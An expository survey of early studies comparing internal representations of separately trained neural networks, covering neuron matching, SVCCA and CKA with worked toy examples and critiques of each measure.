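# Early empirical studies of convergent representations across neural networks

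## What it means for two networks to learn the same thing

An artificial neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. If an engineer trains the same design twice on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights, the two trained networks have different weights but usually nearly the same accuracy. Researchers who study convergent representations want to know how similar two such networks also are internally, in the signals they compute between the photograph and the answer.

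In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether networks that perform equally well have learned largely the same features or radically different ones. A feature is a pattern in the input that makes some part of a network respond, such as an edge, a texture or a face. They had trained four networks that differed only in random initialization, and the four named the right object, out of 1,000 categories, in 58.65 to 58.84 percent of test photographs. They called it convergent learning if the networks' features were largely the same. If the features differ, combining several networks should improve results. If they are the same features in another order, engineers might line the networks up and average their weights.

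Equal accuracy does not show that two networks have learned the same thing, because they can still give different answers. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories were trained in the same way for 10,000 more updates. The two groups ended with average accuracies of 98.60 and 98.48 percent, but the networks in a pair still disagreed on 2.74 percent of inputs, and a score for the difference between their inner layers stayed well above zero.

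Five studies published between 2015 and 2021 tried to measure networks' internal representations directly. Their methods vary in which differences between two networks they ignore. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists two of the five as evidence that networks arrive at similar representations even when their training data or training objectives differ. But in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) still find the notion of convergence underspecified, because one has to know "what exactly converges" before asking whether representations grow more alike.

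### Layers, neurons and activations

A neural network is made up of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has one activation per image. In a convolutional layer, "neuron" means a channel, which applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image and produces a grid of activations. The first layer in Li and colleagues' networks has 96 channels, each with a 55 by 55 grid.

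A layer's representation is the set of activations it produces over a set of inputs. Most comparisons start by arranging these activations in a matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Researchers usually centre the matrix by subtracting each column's average from the entries in that column, so that neurons do not count as different only because their average activations differ.

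Nearly all the early experiments used image networks:

- AlexNet, from 2012, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Li and colleagues used a slightly modified version.
- ResNet, from 2015, is a family of much deeper networks with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output.
- ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs of objects; the usual version has over a million training images in 1,000 categories.
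- Places is a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene, such as kitchen or beach.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 very small colour images in ten categories, which makes experiments cheap.

Top-1 error is the share of images for which a network's best guess is wrong. It was about 41 percent for Li and colleagues' four networks.

### Why the weights are no guide

It might seem simpler to skip the activations and compare the weights. A tiny network shows why this fails. It has one input x and two ReLU neurons. The first neuron multiplies x by 2 and passes its activation on with weight 5; the second multiplies x by −3 and passes its activation on with weight 1. The output is

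5 · ReLU(2x) + 1 · ReLU(−3x).

Swapping the two neurons, each with all its weights, changes the weights from (2, −3) and (5, 1) to (−3, 2) and (1, 5). The output stays the same for every x because the sum has the same two terms in the other order. Averaging the weights of the two versions gives (−0.5, −0.5) and (3, 3). The resulting network outputs 0 for every positive x, while both originals output 10x.

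*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces this permutation symmetry to 1990 work by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. The symmetry holds for any layer that applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron. A layer of 96 neurons can be ordered in 96 factorial ways, roughly 10 to the power of 150, and the network computes the same function in every case. Since training starts from random weights, there is no reason to expect neuron 17 in one network to do the same job as neuron 17 in another.

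Activation matrices partly solve this problem. If a researcher shows both networks the same images, row 3 corresponds to the same image in both matrices. The columns, which correspond to neurons, still don't necessarily match between networks, so a comparison has to account for that.

### How much difference to ignore

A comparison should at least ignore the order of the columns in an activation matrix X, and it may ignore other differences too. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges the usual options in a hierarchy of transformations, three of which matter most here.

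A permutation reorders the neurons and turns X into XP, where P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. A rotation, which here includes reflections, turns X into XQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix. It mixes the neurons but keeps every distance between inputs, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. An invertible linear map turns X into XM, where M is any matrix with an inverse. It can stretch some directions and shrink others, but multiplying by M⁻¹ recovers X. Every permutation is a rotation, and every rotation is an invertible linear map. A score is invariant to one of these transformations if the transformation does not change it.

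An example with four images and four very small layers shows the differences. Layer A has two neurons, whose activations on the four images are a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). Layer B has two neurons with activations (a+b)/√2 and (a−b)/√2. Layer C has two with activations a and 10b. Layer D has three with activations a, b and 3c, where c = (1, −1, −1, 1).

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C | Layer D |
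|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 1, 10 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Image 2 | 1, −1 | 0, 1.41 | 1, −10 | 1, −1, −3 |
| Image 3 | −1, 1 | 0, −1.41 | −1, 10 | −1, 1, −3 |
| Image 4 | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 | −1, −10 | −1, −1, 3 |

The four images form a square in layer A. Layer B rotates the square by 45 degrees and flips one axis, which leaves all distances unchanged. Layer C stretches the square into a long, thin rectangle through an invertible linear map that is not a rotation. Layer D moves images 1 and 4 above the plane of the square and images 2 and 3 below it. No linear map of A yields D, because the height c is not a weighted sum of a and b.

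Researchers disagree about whether B and C should count as the same as A. The argument for ignoring every invertible linear map is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can absorb the inverse of M into its weights without changing the network's output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that such maps can affect training. In the linear case, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, makes progress first along the directions in which the data vary most, so a stretch like the one in C changes what a network learns early. A rotation does not have this effect, and they argue for ignoring only rotations and overall scale.

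For the layer that produces the activations, treating two representations as the same when they differ by a rotation is too permissive. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible linear maps, when applied before a ReLU, have an equivalent that can be applied after it. Only reordering neurons and multiplying each by a positive number qualify. To test this, they took a five-layer network with about 87 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the rest for another 50 epochs (passes through the training images). The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. Single neurons in a ReLU network therefore differ from arbitrary directions in activation space, and a comparison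 that ignores rotation loses this distinction. Klabunde and colleagues give a simpler example from language, in which the axes of word representations stand for scales such as bright to dark, and rotation would destroy their meaning.

### Four senses of "the same"

In the strictest sense, two layers have learned the same thing if they contain the same neurons, so that each neuron in one matches a neuron in the other that responds to the same images, and only the order differs. Layer B fails this test against A because its first neuron responds to image 1, gives zero on images 2 and 3, and goes negative on image 4, and no neuron in A does that. Layer C passes if the comparison ignores each neuron's scale. Layer D has a match for both of A's neurons, plus one extra neuron.

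In a second sense, two layers have learned the same thing if they have the same pattern of similarity, meaning that the same images lie close together and the same images lie far apart, whether or not the individual neurons match. A and B agree perfectly. In both, image 1 is at distance 2 from images 2 and 3, and at 2.8 from image 4. In C, image 1 is still at distance 2 from image 3, but it is at distance 20 from image 2. In D, the nearest neighbour of image 1 is image 4, which was the farthest in A. C has the same neurons as A, up to scale, but a different pattern of similarity, so the senses are not simply ordered from strict to loose when neurons are allowed to differ in scale.

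The question of whether two systems represent things alike is older than the study of deep networks. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) trace it to John Locke, who considered whether one could find out that two people experience colours differently. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) responded to a modern version of the problem. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had argued that nobody could tell whether two networks represent things alike without first knowing that their dimensions mean the same. Laakso and Cottrell replied that one can compare the networks without matching their dimensions, by computing the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs in each network and correlating the two lists of distances.

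One study compared networks with three hidden neurons that sorted light measurements from 627 colour samples into five colours. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same input format but different random initializations, and above 0.8 across three different input formats. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems because the formats themselves were already correlated, two of them almost perfectly.

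Neuroscientists faced a worse version of the same problem, since a model's units have no known correspondence to recorded cells or locations in a brain scan. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by building a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of stimuli for the brain, building another for the model, and comparing the two.

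Two networks can be alike in a strong sense, if the distances between inputs match, or in a weak sense, if only the identity of each input's neighbours matches. In recent models of images and text, You and colleagues measured the two separately. After they corrected for chance, agreement on neighbours generally rose with the models' capacity. When they also required the distances to match closely, agreement was weaker and the trend flattened.

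Two layers can also span the same subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of a layer's neuron response profiles. A, B and C all span the set of profiles of the form ua + vb, although C has a different pattern of similarity. Layer D's subspace contains A's and is larger. Applying an invertible linear map to a layer's neurons leaves its subspace unchanged, so comparing subspaces ignores which directions are strong and which are weak.

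The last sense concerns use. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, start from a task and a family of readouts, the models that one allows to predict the task's labels from the activations. The usable information in a layer Z about a label Y is the amount by which Z lowers the best achievable prediction loss:

I(Z → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

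where H(Y) is the lowest loss that any readout in the family can reach without the activations, and H(Y | Z) the lowest with them. Two layers are the same for the task if neither adds anything usable once the other is available.

Neuron a is enough to tell images 1 and 2 from images 3 and 4, and all four layers are equivalent for that task. A linear readout can tell images 1 and 4 from images 2 and 3 using D's third neuron, c, but it fails on A whatever its weights. Because c is the product of a and b on every image, a readout that can multiply also succeeds on A, and the two layers are equivalent for that readout. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that whether two layers count as the same depends on the power of the readout. They also prove that layers which match on a fine-grained task match on every coarser task that follows from it. Layers that match on a coarse task may still differ on a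 finer one, because two networks can discard different details that the coarse task doesn't need.

However, the similarity of two layers is somewhat related to how they can be used. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that several common similarity scores equal the agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers, averaged over many possible tasks. The scores differ in how they penalize the readout. Because b is stretched in C, recovering it takes a weight ten times smaller from C than from A, so a penalty on large weights favours b in C.

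Networks that compute the same function show most clearly how far these senses can differ. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of weight changes that leave the output exactly as it was. They proved that all these changes act on the activations by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Layer C is an example of rescaling, and layer D of adding. D's third neuron doesn't affect the network's function if the next layer gives it a weight of zero. Small networks that computed exactly the same function could have almost uncorrelated patterns of likeness, while networks with different functions could have highly correlated ones. In practice this freedom is limited, because the version that training produces is not random. Theiss and colleagues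 also give conditions under which choosing the version with the smallest weights leaves a single pattern of likeness, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

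## Matching neurons and subspaces: convergent learning and SVCCA

The most direct way to compare two networks is to look for the same neurons in both. Li and colleagues did this with their four networks by running each on the ImageNet validation images and recording every neuron's activations. In convolutional layers, they treated each spatial position as a separate sample.

For neuron i in one network and neuron j in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation

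c_ij = E[(x_i − μ_i)(y_j − ν_j)] / (σ_i τ_j),

where x_i and y_j are the two neurons' activations, μ_i and ν_j their averages, and σ_i and τ_j their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall exactly together, and it ignores each neuron's scale. For the first convolutional layer, conv1, comparing two networks gives a table of 96 by 96 correlations.

### Pairing neurons one to one

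Li and colleagues used this table to pair neurons in two ways. In a semi-matching, each neuron in the first network is paired with the neuron in the second that it correlates with most, so several neurons may share a partner. In a matching, every neuron gets its own partner, and the algorithm chooses the pairs that maximize the sum of the correlations.

Suppose neuron A in the first network has a correlation of 0.9 with neuron P in the second network and 0.3 with neuron Q, while neuron B in the first network has a correlation of 0.8 with P and 0.1 with Q. The semi-matching pairs both A and B with P. The matching pairs A with Q and B with P, because 0.3 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1, even though A correlates only weakly with Q.

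The two procedures gave the same partner for most neurons in conv1, with correlations from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much weaker match. Li and colleagues suspected that the networks had different numbers of neurons for the same feature. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves one of the six without a real counterpart.

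Correlation picks up only straight-line relationships, so they repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about the other's, whatever the shape of the relationship:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the probability that the two activations take the values a and b together. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same. But the examples shown came from conv1 and conv2, and most of the neurons without partners were in higher layers. In conv4, 92 percent of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5.

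### Predicting a neuron from several others

A neuron without a partner may still be a mixture of several neurons in the other network. Li and colleagues tested this by training a linear map W to predict one network's activations Y from the other's activations X. The training minimized

‖Y − XW‖² + λ Σ |W_ij|,

where the second term penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to zero. (The map resembles the small layers that Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used to join parts of different networks.) The table gives the prediction errors for three strengths of the penalty λ, beside the share of neurons without a partner.

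| Layer | Neurons | No partner above 0.5 | Error, λ = 0 | Error, λ = 0.001 | Error, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of 0.001 set most weights to zero and barely raised the error. With that penalty, the map for conv2 used an average of 2.5 neurons to predict each neuron. For conv1, Li and colleagues chose a somewhat stronger penalty, with which the map used an average of 4.7 neurons and had an error of 0.235.

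From conv3 up, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why. The networks might differ there, or the training of the map might have gone wrong. The table gives some reason to suspect the training, because in conv5 the map without a penalty did worse than the map with the strongest penalty. A map without a penalty can use any weights that a penalized map can, so if fully trained it should fit at least as well. Either the training had not finished or the map had overfitted, and in both cases a high error is weak evidence that the networks had learned different things.

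Li and colleagues concluded that neurons span small subspaces that several networks share, but that the axes within those subspaces differ between networks. For instance, when they grouped correlated neurons from two networks, one group had four neurons from the first and three from the second, all responding to green objects. They described the first two layers as a mixture of a local code, in which one neuron represents a feature, and a slightly distributed code, in which a few neurons represent it together.

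The study had no null baseline, such as the best correlations between two untrained networks, so it is hard to know how many of the pairs correlated above 0.5 are due to learning.

### Later searches for recurring neurons

In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) looked for matching groups of neurons in two networks. They represented each neuron as a vector of its activations on all the inputs. Two groups, one from each network, match if every vector in either group can be approximated by a weighted sum of the other group's vectors, with an error of at most a fraction ε of that vector's length. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly removes those that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot approximate this closely, until no more drop out. The similarity score is the share of neurons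 that remain.

For example, layer A from the previous section has neurons a and b, and layer D has a, b and 3c. The algorithm removes 3c and keeps the other four neurons, so the score is 4/5. Layer B has neurons (a+b)/√2 and (a−b)/√2. A and B get the full score of 1, although no single neuron in A matches a single neuron in B.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The similarity score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output. They suggested that neurons near the input have few weights, which leaves little room for them to differ, and that layers near the output are similar because two accurate networks must give nearly the same output. Even in these layers, almost no small groups of neurons matched.

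They left open whether the networks really learn different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor measure. The test is strict. If a centred neuron correlates at 0.9 with its best prediction from the other network, the error is still 44 percent of the neuron's length, and each neuron that drops out leaves fewer to predict the rest.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) supplied the missing baseline in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They reordered one network's neurons to match another's as well as possible, then measured the correlation between the matched neurons. In ResNets on CIFAR-10, the correlation hardly changed as they made the layers up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, it was higher between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. Li and colleagues used AlexNet-style networks in 2015, so this result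 doesn't overturn their numbers, but it does mean that correlation between neurons is not by itself a sign of convergent learning.

Some sets of axes for a layer are much better than others. Brown and colleagues rotated a layer at random, froze it and retrained the layers above. When they did this to one layer after another, the network lost about as much accuracy as if those layers had kept random weights. This agrees with Godfrey and colleagues' finding that reordering harms networks much less than rotation does. Still, there are many good sets of axes, and separate training runs arrive at different ones. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of layers from one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from a new random start, the neurons in the two networks correlated much more strongly.

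Recent work on language models suggests that a minority of neurons do recur. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five small language models of the same design, trained separately. For each neuron, they took the best correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted the best correlation after randomly mixing that model's neurons. By the last checkpoint they examined, this excess was above 0.4 for 11.3 percent of neurons, above 0.5 for 5.7 percent and above 0.6 for 2.4 percent. Setting the recurring neurons to zero changed the models' predictions far more than setting all the others to zero, although the others made up about 95 percent of neurons.

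Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to language models with up to 30 billion weights and image models with up to 5 billion. They counted a neuron as recurring if it and a neuron in a separately trained model were each other's best match. The number of recurring neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to 40 percent of what it was. Untrained networks had few such pairs, and the number did not grow with size. (Brown and colleagues averaged over all neurons, including the many without a good partner, which may be why their untrained networks looked more alike.)

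Dravid and colleagues attribute the falling share to networks having more features to represent than neurons. In their account, the most useful features get their own neurons, and the rest share neurons in combinations that vary between networks. Consistent with this, recurring neurons were more selective than the others, and more so in larger models.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that every neuron would recur across networks under certain conditions. They assume that a small set of hidden variables with a particular sparse distribution generates the data. If the layer has exactly as many neurons as there are variables, activations cannot be negative, and training favours small activations, then the best solution gives each variable its own neuron. Any two networks that reach this solution have the same neurons, up to order and scale. In their simulations, neurons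 mixed several variables when activations could be negative or the variables lacked the sparse distribution. Real networks are unlikely to have exactly as many neurons in a layer as there are variables.

### Comparing subspaces with CCA

If networks share subspaces but not axes, researchers can compare the subspaces directly instead of matching neurons. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) did this in *SVCCA* using canonical correlation analysis, a much older statistical method. They too treated a neuron as a vector of activations over the inputs, and a layer as the subspace that its neurons span.

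CCA looks for a weighted sum of neurons in X and a weighted sum of neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. For centred activation matrices X and Y, the i-th canonical correlation is

ρ_i = max corr(Xw_i, Yv_i), with Xw_i ⊥ Xw_j and Yv_i ⊥ Yv_j for every j < i,

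where the maximum is over the weight vectors w_i and v_i. The similarity score is the average of the ρ_i. In practice no search is necessary. If the columns of Q_X and Q_Y are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the two subspaces, the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y.

For layers A and B, this product is the table of correlations between their neurons:

| | (a+b)/√2 | (a−b)/√2 |
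|---|---|---|
| a | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| b | 0.71 | −0.71 |

No neuron in A has a correlation above 0.71 in absolute value with any neuron in B, so neuron matching finds only moderate agreement. Both singular values of the table are 1, because adding B's two neurons gives a multiple of a and subtracting them gives a multiple of b. For layer C, with neurons a and 10b, the best neuron correlations and the canonical correlations with A are all 1, because rescaling a neuron changes neither measure.

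Before applying CCA, SVCCA uses a singular value decomposition to sort each layer's directions by how much the activations vary along them. Raghu and colleagues kept only the top directions needed to explain 99 percent of the variance. They argued that many of the discarded directions are noise, which plain CCA weights as heavily as the ones they kept.

The extra step does not fix every problem with the average. SVCCA keeps D's third neuron, which accounts for 9/11 of D's variance, but layers A and D still get a score of 1 because the average runs over only the smaller layer's two directions. The difference between the layers shows only in the number of directions SVCCA keeps for each.

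### What SVCCA found

Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and found the directions along which their activations were most correlated. They kept only the top directions in a fully connected layer of 512 neurons. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512, without retraining. When they instead kept random neurons or the most active ones, they needed far more than 25 to reach the same accuracy. Because both baselines keep whole neurons, the experiment doesn't show whether the directions of greatest variance in a single network would have done just as well.

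These directions also did not align with single neurons. Even the 100 neurons most important to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than those directions. Each direction therefore involved at least five neurons on average. Li and colleagues needed only 2.5 neurons in conv2, but that was a much lower layer of a different network.

Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer at many points in training with its own final state. They found that layers generally settled from the bottom up, except for the very top ones. They used this finding to save computation by freezing layers one after another, starting with the lowest, as training went on. Networks trained this way also did slightly better on new images.

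Raghu and colleagues also compared a plain convolutional network with a ResNet and found that their representations were most similar in the lower layers and grew less similar in higher ones. Wang and colleagues' explanation for high scores near the input, that simple filters receiving the same images can differ only slightly, could apply here too.

### Where ignoring linear maps breaks down

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of either layer. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score s with this property cannot distinguish between layers of the same size when there are too few inputs. If X and Y are activation matrices of the same size for n inputs, with at least n neurons each and linearly independent rows, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every third layer Z.

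The proof is short when the layers have exactly n neurons. X has an inverse, so M = X⁻¹Y is an invertible linear map with XM = Y, and a score that is invariant to such maps must be the same for X and Y. For layers with more than n neurons, Kornblith and colleagues add rows to both matrices to make them square, then use the same argument.

Centring the activations removes one dimension, so CCA reaches this limit at n − 1 neurons. With four images, three independent neurons are enough. For example, a new layer E might have neurons (3, −1, −1, −1), (0, 2, −1, −1) and (0, 0, 1, −1). Images 3 and 4 are the closest pair in E, at distance 2, but they are 6.3 apart in layer D, which is the largest distance between any two images in that layer. All three canonical correlations between D and E are still 1, because three independent centred neurons span every possible centred response to four images.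 Assigning E's rows to the wrong images would not change the score.

The score is inflated well before that point. If two layers are unrelated and point in random directions, their expected average squared canonical correlation is p/(n − 1), where p is the number of neurons in the larger layer and n is the number of images. For two layers of 512 neurons, this value is about 0.05 with 10,000 images and 0.51 with 1,000.

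Convolutional layers make the problem worse. To compare different layers, Raghu and colleagues counted every position of every channel as a separate neuron. By that count the first layer in Li and colleagues' networks has 290,400 neurons, almost five times the number of images in CIFAR-10.

SVCCA can drop enough weak directions to leave fewer directions than inputs, but then some invertible linear maps change the score. In layer C, neuron 10b accounts for 100/101 of the variance, just over 99 percent, so SVCCA drops a. When each layer is compared with a layer whose only neuron is a, layer A scores 1 and layer C scores 0, although C is only a stretched version of A.

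Kornblith and colleagues raised another objection, which using more images doesn't resolve. CCA gives the same score whether two networks agree only on their strongest directions or only on an equal number of weak ones. But separately trained networks resemble each other in their strongest directions. When Kornblith and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along the two strongest directions of a middle layer, networks with different starting weights produced similar plots. SVCCA missed much of this agreement, and when they used it to find the corresponding layer in a second network, the result was usually wrong.

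## Comparing which inputs two layers treat as alike: CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a different score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), to give the strongest directions more weight. Like Laakso and Cottrell's method, it compares pairs of inputs instead of neurons.

### From activations to a score

CKA starts with a similarity table for each layer, with a row and a column for every input. Each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activations, found by multiplying each neuron's two activations and adding up the products. When activations are measured from each neuron's average, an entry is positive if the two inputs mostly push neurons to the same side of their averages, and negative if they mostly push them to opposite sides. For an activation matrix X with one row per input, the table is XXᵀ.

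The activations need centring first. Otherwise a neuron that is strongly active on every input would add a large number to every entry, and all inputs would look alike.

To compare two layers, CKA multiplies the matching entries of their two tables and adds up the products. The sum is large if the same pairs of inputs are alike in both layers. It also grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides it by the norms of the two tables, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

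The first row of the table of likeness for each of the four small layers from earlier shows how this works:

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C | Layer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 with itself | 2 | 2 | 101 | 11 |
| Image 1 with image 2 | 0 | 0 | −99 | −9 |
| Image 1 with image 3 | 0 | 0 | 99 | −9 |
| Image 1 with image 4 | −2 | −2 | −101 | 7 |
| CKA with layer A | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

For A and D, the products in this row add up to 2 · 11 + (−2) · 7 = 8. Each of the other three rows also gives 8, so the total is 32. The norms of the two tables are 5.66 and 36.4, and 32 / (5.66 · 36.4) is about 0.16.

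With many inputs these tables become very large, but there is a shortcut. The sum of products equals the sum of the squared dot products between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y, so

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The same score can be written in terms of directions. Let u_i be the perpendicular directions of X, each scaled to length 1, and λ_i the variance along each. Let v_j and μ_j be the same for Y. The average squared canonical correlation is Σ (u_i · v_j)² divided by the number of directions in the smaller layer. CKA is

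Σ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / (√Σλ_i² √Σμ_j²),

so it is CCA with each pair of directions weighted by its variances. In A, the directions a and b have equal variance, while in C their variances are in the ratio 1 to 100. This gives (1 + 100) / (√2 · √10,001), or 0.71, where CCA gives 1. Rotating a layer or rescaling it as a whole leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction does not.

This is the linear version of CKA. Kornblith and colleagues also tried replacing the dot product with a function that decreases with the distance between two inputs, and got similar results in most experiments.

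### What Kornblith and colleagues found

To test the score, they trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. For every layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in each of the others and counted how often it was at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the layer at the same depth 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for linear regression, which predicts one layer's neurons from the other's, and 15.1 percent for the better of two SVCCA variants. Random guessing among the nine layers would be correct about 11 percent of the time.

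The test assumes that corresponding layers should be the most alike, which is plausible for networks of the same design. It also counts a match whenever the corresponding layer scores highest, however small the lead, so the 99.3 percent result doesn't measure how similar the layers are.

CKA's lead also depended on the kind of network. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test with ten Transformers, the design behind current language models, trained to translate English into German. All the similarity scores passed the test. When they used the activations straight after each layer's main operation, one CCA variant identified 95.3 percent of layers and linear CKA identified 86.0 percent. They had 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) as inputs and all layers had the same width, so CCA was not limited by a shortage of inputs, as it is in convolutional networks.

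They then used CKA to study how a network's design affects its representations. When they made a plain convolutional network eight times deeper, more than half of its layers became very similar to the last one, and accuracy fell from 93.9 to 91.3 percent. Simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that these layers added nothing, because their accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

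Wider networks resembled each other more, with CKA between them approaching 1 as the layers widened. It levelled off at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 also resembled networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, but only in the early layers. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so the architecture alone does not explain the shared early representations.

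Kornblith and colleagues also looked at which directions two networks shared. In the layer before the output, which has 64 neurons, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the number of categories in CIFAR-10. Any accurate network has to separate the ten categories there, which might account for much of the similarity. But the networks also represented differences between images in the same category similarly, since average CKA within categories was close to CKA for all images together.

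### Does CKA track differences that matter?

A score that gives more weight to strong directions may miss important changes in weak ones. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on BERT, a language model from 2018. They deleted directions from its last layer, starting with the weakest, and trained a linear classifier on the remaining directions to predict whether a film review was positive. They counted a change as detectable once the original and reduced layers differed more, according to the score, than two networks with different random initializations.

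With CKA, they had to delete 97 percent of the directions to reach the threshold. By then the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing gives 50. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of a layer's activity, reached the threshold with about 55 percent of directions deleted and accuracy at 75 percent. Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, reached it with about 85 percent deleted and accuracy at 70 percent.

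CKA did better than projection-weighted CCA in a test of random initialization. By projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of another BERT than from any other layer in its own network. By CKA, it was closer to layer 7 of the other BERT than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network.

Ding and colleagues then tested more generally whether layers that are further apart by a given score also differ more in function. The table gives the rank correlations between the score's distances and the differences in function, where 1 would mean that both follow the same order.

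| What varied between networks | Difference in function | CKA | Procrustes | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization and layer depth | Classifier accuracy on film reviews | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Initialization and deleted directions | Classifier accuracy on film reviews | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning (further training on one task) | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
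| Initial training and fine-tuning | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| Initialization of image networks | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.041 | 0.060 | – |

The last four rows concern out-of-distribution accuracy, or accuracy on inputs unlike those in training. Ding and colleagues computed the scores on ordinary inputs only. In the third row, 100 models with similar accuracy on ordinary sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on the misleading ones, and all three scores reflected some of this difference. So some of the differences caused by random choices in training affect accuracy, and a test that favors scores for ignoring such differences can favor a score that misses ones that matter. None of the scores was much use in the last three rows.

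CKA can change a great deal even when a layer's usefulness does not. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites work by MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showing that moving a subset of the points in a representation can strongly affect CKA. Davari and colleagues could also deliberately raise or lower the score without changing what the network did.

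Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and someone raises one neuron's activation by 100 standard deviations on a random one percent of the inputs. That neuron's variance becomes 100 times larger. CKA between the old and new layers is then 100 / (√100 · √(99 + 100²)), or about 0.1, even though 99 of the 100 neurons have the same activations as before, and the remaining neuron changed on only one percent of the inputs.

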